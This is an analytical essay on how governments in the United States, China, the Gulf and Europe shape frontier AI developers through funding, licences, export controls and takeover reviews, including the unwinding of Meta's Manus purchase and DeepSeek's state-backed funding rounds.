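Soft nationalisation means growing government control over a company through contracts, licences and personnel, without a change of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this is already happening in the United States and will go further. It sets out three expected stages. Officials first monitor developers through reports and model tests. They then require permission for some releases and users. Finally, they bring developers into government operations through classified projects, dependence on defence contracts and priority access to chips and power. The article treats outright seizure as a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

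The argument that governments will drift in this direction rests on how disputes end. Each one reveals that nobody has clear authority to decide, so officials seek new powers to avoid improvising again. Developers have reasons to go along, since they need help with permits, electricity and exports. The Cairo Review lists four events that could speed up the process:

- a model passes a widely recognised danger threshold
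- regulators learn of an important training run too late
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- a rival such as China makes a military breakthrough

A full takeover would be much harder. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their latest valuations would cost $2.75 trillion, nearly 40% of a year's federal spending, and many of the researchers might leave. The president probably couldn't seize the companies without Congress's approval. The Supreme Court made Harry Truman return the steel mills he seized during the Korean War. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

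Much of what happened in 2026 supports the prediction that government control would grow. By May, five leading developers had agreed to government testing. In June and July, officials decided who could use new models, and the National Security Agency also began using Mythos that year. Trump's part in Huang's return to Nvidia also suggests that a president doesn't need shares to influence who runs a company.

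Other events fit this sequence of stages less well. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report safety tests, but Trump dropped that requirement in 2025, so the first stage can be reversed. The second stage then began while the first was still formally voluntary. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its systems, although it could have tried to compel the company to stay, and the June restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 ended within weeks. Bessent's insistence that developers remain responsible for harm suggests why control may stop short of ownership. Officials who influence a release informally can still blame the company if it goes wrong, but the government would have to answer for the release if it owned the company.

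The prediction needs a clearer test, because almost any new rule could count as another step towards nationalisation. One test would be whether officials let a developer release a closed model more dangerous than Mythos without delaying it or choosing its first users. If they did, the summer of 2026 would look more like a brief panic than a stage in a longer process.

### A joint project with allies

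Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to train frontier models at shared, heavily guarded facilities. They would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it worked, gradually absorb the remaining private projects and eventually negotiate agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries and companies a reason to join.

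Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that, so the choice would be between a giant project run by big technology companies, one run by a single state and one shared among allies. Belfield argues that an allied project could be more legitimate and secure than the others, that rivals would find it less threatening, and that no single government or company could direct it for its own ends. But Belfield acknowledges that the case for an allied project would weaken if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers found much cheaper methods.

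Belfield thought no start-up could raise enough to cover the cost, but the money raised in 2026 counts against this. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised about $183 billion in a year. If investors lost confidence before 2030, a shared public project could become attractive again.

American policy has also weakened the incentive to join. Access to chips is a strong reason to accept shared rules only if outsiders can't get them, and in 2026 Washington approved large sales to China. The Genesis Mission shows that the government and companies can pool resources, but it is an American programme, and its members' pledges would not cover one frontier developer's costs for a week. The closest proposals from industry are for common rules. Altman called in July for an American-led forum to set standards, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested an international body that might include China.

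Allies have more reason to want a share in a frontier project because the Fable order cut off their companies overnight. For the same reason, they would probably want a binding guarantee that the United States could not switch off the shared model, and copies of its weights in their own countries. Agreeing to these terms would require the United States to give up some of the control it acquired during 2026.

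## How China, the Gulf states and Europe combine public goals and private money

Few allies could join such a project as equals, because hardly any have a frontier developer or enough chips to train a frontier model. Governments outside the United States have had to rely on their existing advantages. China has skilled developers and a huge home market, the Gulf monarchies have oil wealth and cheap electricity, and European countries have rich customers and strong regulators.

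| | United States | China | Gulf states | Europe and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the money?** | Private investors, cloud and chip companies | Founders, technology companies and state-backed investors | State funds built on oil and gas income | Private investors, many of them American, and smaller public programmes |
| **Who chooses the projects?** | Companies | Companies, within priorities the state sets | Rulers and their fund managers | Companies, except for publicly supported computing centres |
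| **What can the state forbid?** | Exports and, in practice, some releases | Foreign takeovers, overseas listings and purchases of foreign chips | Almost anything at home | Takeovers, and products that break its rules |
| **What can it not obtain?** | Frontier models without private developers | Enough advanced chips | Chips without American consent | A guaranteed supply of frontier models |

### Who pays for Chinese AI

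Much of China's public investment in technology passes through guidance funds, in which a government provides part of the capital and uses it to attract other investors. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund, and state-owned companies, banks and private investors add 800 million. The city chooses the industries, and a professional manager picks companies within them. The city may also require the fund to invest one and a half times the city's contribution, here 300 million yuan, in local firms. The city therefore influences how a billion yuan is spent while supplying a fifth of it. By the end of 2024, China had about 2,000 such funds with a combined fundraising target of over 12 trillion yuan, though they had raised much less.

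Cities use these funds to compete for companies. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into the developer Zhipu within a few weeks. The money helped Zhipu, but the country gains little when cities bid against each other for the same firm. Two months earlier, the central government had told local officials to stop creating funds just to lure businesses from elsewhere.

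China's central government started a National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The money came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, which has 344 billion yuan. Alibaba alone announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The largest pool of central money is therefore for chips, while companies pay for most of the models and data centres.

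DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for research with his hedge fund's profits. Then computing costs rose and rivals used share options to lure its researchers away. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) lists the main investors. The investors' shares of the round below assume a total of exactly 50 billion yuan.

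| Investor | Amount (yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion | 40% |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 20% |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 9 billion together | 18% |
| The battery maker CATL | 5 billion | 10% |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | 2% |
| Others | about 5 billion | 10% |

Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that, before DeepSeek's funding round closed, people had expected the state's chip fund to lead it. The national AI fund ended up with a small stake on special terms. It bought its shares directly, can vote and can sell at any time, while the other outside investors had to join a partnership managed by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, give up any vote and accept a five-year ban on selling. But at the 400 billion yuan valuation Jiang reports, a billion yuan buys only 0.25% of the company,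 so the fund could never outvote Liang. Officials probably value direct contact with the company more than the vote.

State-owned companies contributed more to the second round, in November. DeepSeek has not announced how much it raised, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier reports of about 105.5 billion yuan. That fits the company records, which show the new investors' partnership holding 17.3% of a company worth 615.5 billion yuan. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities, both under state control, each supplied about 7.7% of the money. Their combined investment was roughly 16 billion yuan, 16 times what the national AI fund had invested in June. Tencent and CATL were still the largest contributors.

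Moonshot has a similar mix of backers. It raised $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported that in May it was closing a $2 billion round led by the delivery company Meituan, with China Mobile and CITIC's private equity arm taking part. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* that a July round raised over $3.5 billion. The three rounds total about $6.2 billion, enough to cover Anthropic's operating expenses for a month. DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion, an eighth of what Anthropic raised in the same year.

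Fortune (2026) contrasts the American model with China's, where state-backed capital anchors some of the biggest funding rounds. This describes chipmakers such as Moore Threads better than DeepSeek, whose first round depended on its founder and a few technology companies. Chinese model developers also rely on private money, but a much larger share of their backers answer to the state than in the United States.

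### The state as the owner of a platform

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that Beijing's investment in DeepSeek is more than support for a national champion. She and S. Alex Yang of the London Business School call the Chinese approach "platform state capitalism", because they think the government manages innovation much as a company runs a large digital platform. In their account, the government first attracts firms with subsidies and other incentives, then regulates how they deal with each other, and finally makes it hard for them to leave.

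Big technology companies invest in a similar way. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly through credit for its own cloud services, which ties the developers to Alibaba. According to Zhang, the national AI fund wants to connect DeepSeek with Chinese hardware. DeepSeek gives its models away and people use them worldwide, so if the models run well on Huawei's chips, more developers have a reason to buy those chips. The fund's return would then include sales by companies it may not own.

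DeepSeek adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips before the state fund invested, so the investment cannot have caused this. It had also tried to train V4 on Huawei chips and failed, and a shareholder's encouragement to use domestic hardware cannot make that hardware good enough. Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases probably creates more demand for Huawei's chips than a stake of a quarter of one percent does.

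Zhang also concludes that Chinese state investment should not be dismissed as more inefficient spending. She acknowledges the corruption and waste in the earlier semiconductor funds but thinks critics have missed a change of strategy. Her evidence supports the claim that the strategy is coherent, but it doesn't show that the money is well spent. DeepSeek, the best advertisement for Chinese AI, became famous without any of that money. The comparison with a platform is also limited, because app developers who dislike Apple's terms can concentrate on Android phones, which restrains Apple, while Chinese founders have much less choice.

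### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks for users. The Chinese start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, launched it in March 2025 from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off staff in China and stopped serving Chinese customers. In late December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

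On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, officials called Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Meta said that month that the purchase met all legal requirements. Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that on April 27 the state planning agency announced in one line that it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and that the parties must withdraw the deal. The order came from the agency's office for security reviews of foreign investment. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) called the order China's most direct intervention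 of its kind.

Beijing argued that Chinese engineers and infrastructure had made Manus possible, and that the company had cut its ties to China as soon as it had American money. *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026) quotes state television as saying the ban targeted companies that go abroad by "taking a bath", meaning washing off their Chinese origins. Other governments also undo foreign takeovers. The United States made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020 because of worries about Americans' personal data. But Grindr was still an American business, whereas Manus had already left China, so Beijing's power over the deal came largely from its power over the founders.

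Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus took until August. Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since Meta took over, and gave them until August 23 to save copies, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia, had all backed Manus before the sale, and they bought Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid. Tencent became the largest shareholder, with a minority stake. A person familiar with the arrangement said that regulators led it and private investors supplied the money for Meta's exit.

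Meta recovered the money it paid for Manus but missed out on the increase in the company's value. Manus's yearly subscription income had risen from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). If investors had still valued the company at 20 times that income, it would have been worth $8 billion to $10 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the growth came through Meta's advertising system.

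Manus has done well since the separation. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that it was running independently under its founders again by early September. In October it raised over 500 million US dollars in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Beijing could enforce its ban without destroying the company because Chinese investors had enough money to replace the American buyer.

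Beijing also controls whether Chinese companies can list their shares in Hong Kong. They need approval from the mainland securities regulator, which may be hard to get in a strategic field, as Gordon (2026) points out in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*. DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai instead, where foreign investors have less access. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong, so the outcome of its application will show how far the regulator lets a leading developer raise money from foreigners.

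### Retaliation for the American lists

China can also put pressure on foreign companies. On June 22, 2026, its commerce and finance ministries announced measures against 56 American entities, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of Chinese military companies. The commerce ministry placed ten under export control, which bars anyone in any country from supplying them with Chinese dual-use goods. The ten include the drone maker Red Cat and the mining company USA Rare Earth. The finance ministry barred public bodies from buying products from the other 46, which include parts of Lockheed Martin and Boeing.

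Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* observes that the measures mostly affect industries in which very little trade remains, and takes this as a sign that Beijing wanted to avoid escalation. The ban on buying from Lockheed Martin is mostly symbolic, since the Chinese government was very unlikely to buy its missiles anyway. The export controls could do more damage, because small drones depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets.

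The law firm mentions no frontier developer among the targets. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and OpenAI doesn't offer its services there, so a procurement ban would cost them nothing. China's strongest leverage over American developers is its control of minerals used in electronics and weapons. Restricting the supply of these minerals would also hurt many other industries and would probably end the trade truce.

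### Telling a civilian company from a military one

American officials have to judge whether a Chinese company that buys a chip will use it for shopping recommendations or for weapons. Kot calls the ease of judging this "dual-use distinguishability" and argues that it falls as companies grow closer to the state and the armed forces. When officials cannot tell the uses apart, they tend to assume the chip is for weapons and restrict both uses.

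Kot traces American export policy towards China from the 1990s. At first, officials generally approved dual-use exports to civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That policy works only if officials can tell who the real user is. Under Xi Jinping, China's government did more to bring private companies and the armed forces together, and American officials came to believe that a growing number of firms had military links. They moved from restricting particular users to restricting whole classes of technology for all of China, most clearly with the chip controls of October 2022.

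China was also growing stronger during this period, which could have led to tighter controls even if every civilian company had been easy to identify. One country's history isn't enough to separate the two causes. Events since the thesis appeared in 2025 fit its argument less well. In 2026 the United States approved large sales of H200 chips to companies that the Pentagon was listing as military at about the same time. Nothing had made those buyers look more civilian. The difficulty of telling civilian companies from military ones helps explain why the controls became so broad, but the trade truce and Nvidia's lobbying better explain why officials relaxed them.

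The theory also implies that a private Chinese developer is in a difficult position. To reassure Americans, it would have to cut its ties to the state, as Manus tried to do, and Beijing now treats that as an offence. If it stays and accepts a state shareholder, it can raise money easily at home but looks more like an arm of the government to foreigners. DeepSeek's special terms for the national AI fund take very little control from Liang, but they give American officials another reason to call the company state-controlled. The Entity List and accusations of distillation add to the suspicion.

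A company in this position has few remedies, and the best are in American courts. Alibaba sued in California the day after the Chinese measures, arguing that the Pentagon's listing has "no basis in fact or law". The phone maker Xiaomi won a similar case in 2021 and came off the list, but the drone maker DJI lost one in 2025. The law firm Arnold & Porter knew of no legal challenge to the Chinese restrictions. A founder who wants to sell to a foreign company one day would be wise to start the business abroad, since moving it later no longer works. If many founders do this, Beijing will have kept Manus but lost companies that would otherwise have started in China.

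### Gulf money for American chips

Gulf governments have plenty of money but no frontier developer. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, has invested in xAI. These minority stakes bring little formal control, but an investor who might fund the next round still has influence. Dario Amodei acknowledged this risk in a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff that Wired obtained, but he wanted to accept Gulf money because he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it.

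The Gulf states also want data centres at home, which require American chips and therefore American export licences. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced an agreement that exchanges Emirati investment in the United States for access to those chips.

| Part of the agreement | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Site** | A campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, built by the Emirati company G42. OpenAI and Oracle would run a one-gigawatt section |
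| **Chips** | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Reuters' account of the preliminary terms. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies working there |
| **Investment** | The UAE pays for data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those at home |
| **Security** | The UAE brings its rules into line with American ones to keep chips from reaching others |

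In a full year G42 would receive 100,000 chips and American companies 400,000. The UAE would supply the land and electricity, pay for equally large centres in America, and let foreign companies run about four-fifths of the computing power on its soil. In return it would gain income and nearby computing power, and give the American government a reason to care about its safety. G42 had already made one concession, removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

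The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy chips for itself until November 2025. It allowed the company up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, about a third of the yearly share G42 had expected, with strict security and reporting requirements. Humain got the same amount. Even counting each GB300 as three H200s, G42's approval equals 105,000 H200s, about an eighth of the number that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. American companies in the UAE could import chips under their own licences, so the country as a whole was better off than these figures suggest. Still, a partner that had accepted nearly every American condition might question what it had gained in return.

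In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but the promise is difficult to check. It would amount to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's GDP, so it probably includes investments its funds would have made anyway.

Private interests complicate the agreement further. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company he backed had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million, days before Trump took office. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the purchase influenced the chip agreement. But the purchase makes it harder for the American public to trust that officials judged the licences on their merits.

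By Kot's measures, few if any countries have less separation between business and state than the UAE. Washington approved the chips anyway, presumably because it worries less about how the UAE's own army would use them than about whether they might reach China. The difficulty of telling civilian from military use seems to matter to the United States mainly when it already regards the country as a rival.

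### European plans and American models

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. According to Xinhua, she also said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. The gigafactories' cost equals about 6% of that sum, but technological sovereignty covers much more than computing power.

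Each centre would cost a little over €4 billion on average. The Commission originally envisaged about 100,000 advanced chips in each, which alone would use up most of the budget at $40,000 a chip. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest the equivalent of €30 billion in about two and a half weeks.

Groups of companies and public bodies propose the sites, and the EU and national governments choose among them. The Commission wants private partners to supply most of the money, so the centres need paying customers. Europe's leading developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Anthropic raised nearly a hundred times as much in the year to November 2026. If European developers cannot use all the capacity of seven centres, the operators will have to attract ordinary businesses or rent to American developers,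 which would bring in revenue but would not give Europe a model of its own.

Britain's public programme is smaller. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while xAI's first installation in Memphis had 18 times as many. The government has also set aside up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. These sums can fund university research and help new firms, but neither would cover a frontier developer's costs for more than a few days.

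European regulators can forbid AI companies from doing many things, but they cannot make them offer a product. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide sales. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer the EU a new Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Fable order of June 2026 showed that the US government could also cut off European customers, whatever the developer wanted.

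In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, for a reported £400 million. Until 2022, British ministers had no law designed to stop such a sale on security grounds. If they blocked a similar sale now, the developer would need another source of money. In the Manus case, Beijing had Tencent and several rich investment firms ready to replace Meta. A British or French government that blocked an American buyer might leave the company independent but without enough money to stay at the frontier.

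### Whether defence spending could help Europe catch up

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Europe and other middle powers could use military spending to build their own AI industries. Governments are spending more on defence and giving AI a growing share of it. Military orders would give young companies income and experience, and the benefits could spread to civilian work, as they did when Cold War contracts helped to create Silicon Valley.

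Private investors are also funding defence. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for all of 2024. Part of that went to American start-ups, and the four big American companies invest as much as the whole sum in four days. Defence money on this scale could support companies that make drones or analyse satellite images, but it could not pay for a frontier developer.

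Bego thinks smaller countries can do better in the races to spread AI through the economy and find new uses for it than in the race to build the best models, so her argument doesn't require Europe to reach the frontier. If investors lost faith in the huge spending on frontier models, attention might move to cheaper and open models, which would help these countries further. She also warns that governments might step in to keep the spending going, and that countries could end up with incompatible systems, which would be a serious problem for NATO armies that expect to fight side by side.

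The argument is weakest where it assumes fairly steady technical progress. A "good enough" model can translate documents or guide a drone, but it may not be able to protect a power grid from an attacker using something as capable as Mythos. Europe could then have a healthy AI industry and still need American permission for the systems it most urgently wanted.

Conditions on public money may matter as much as the amount. The EU's €150 billion programme of defence loans, agreed in 2025, generally requires that no more than 35% of a product's component costs come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. This rule would favour a European drone company over an American one. But it may do little to reduce dependence on foreign AI models, because a drone could meet the cost limit and still rely on software whose supply the US government can stop.
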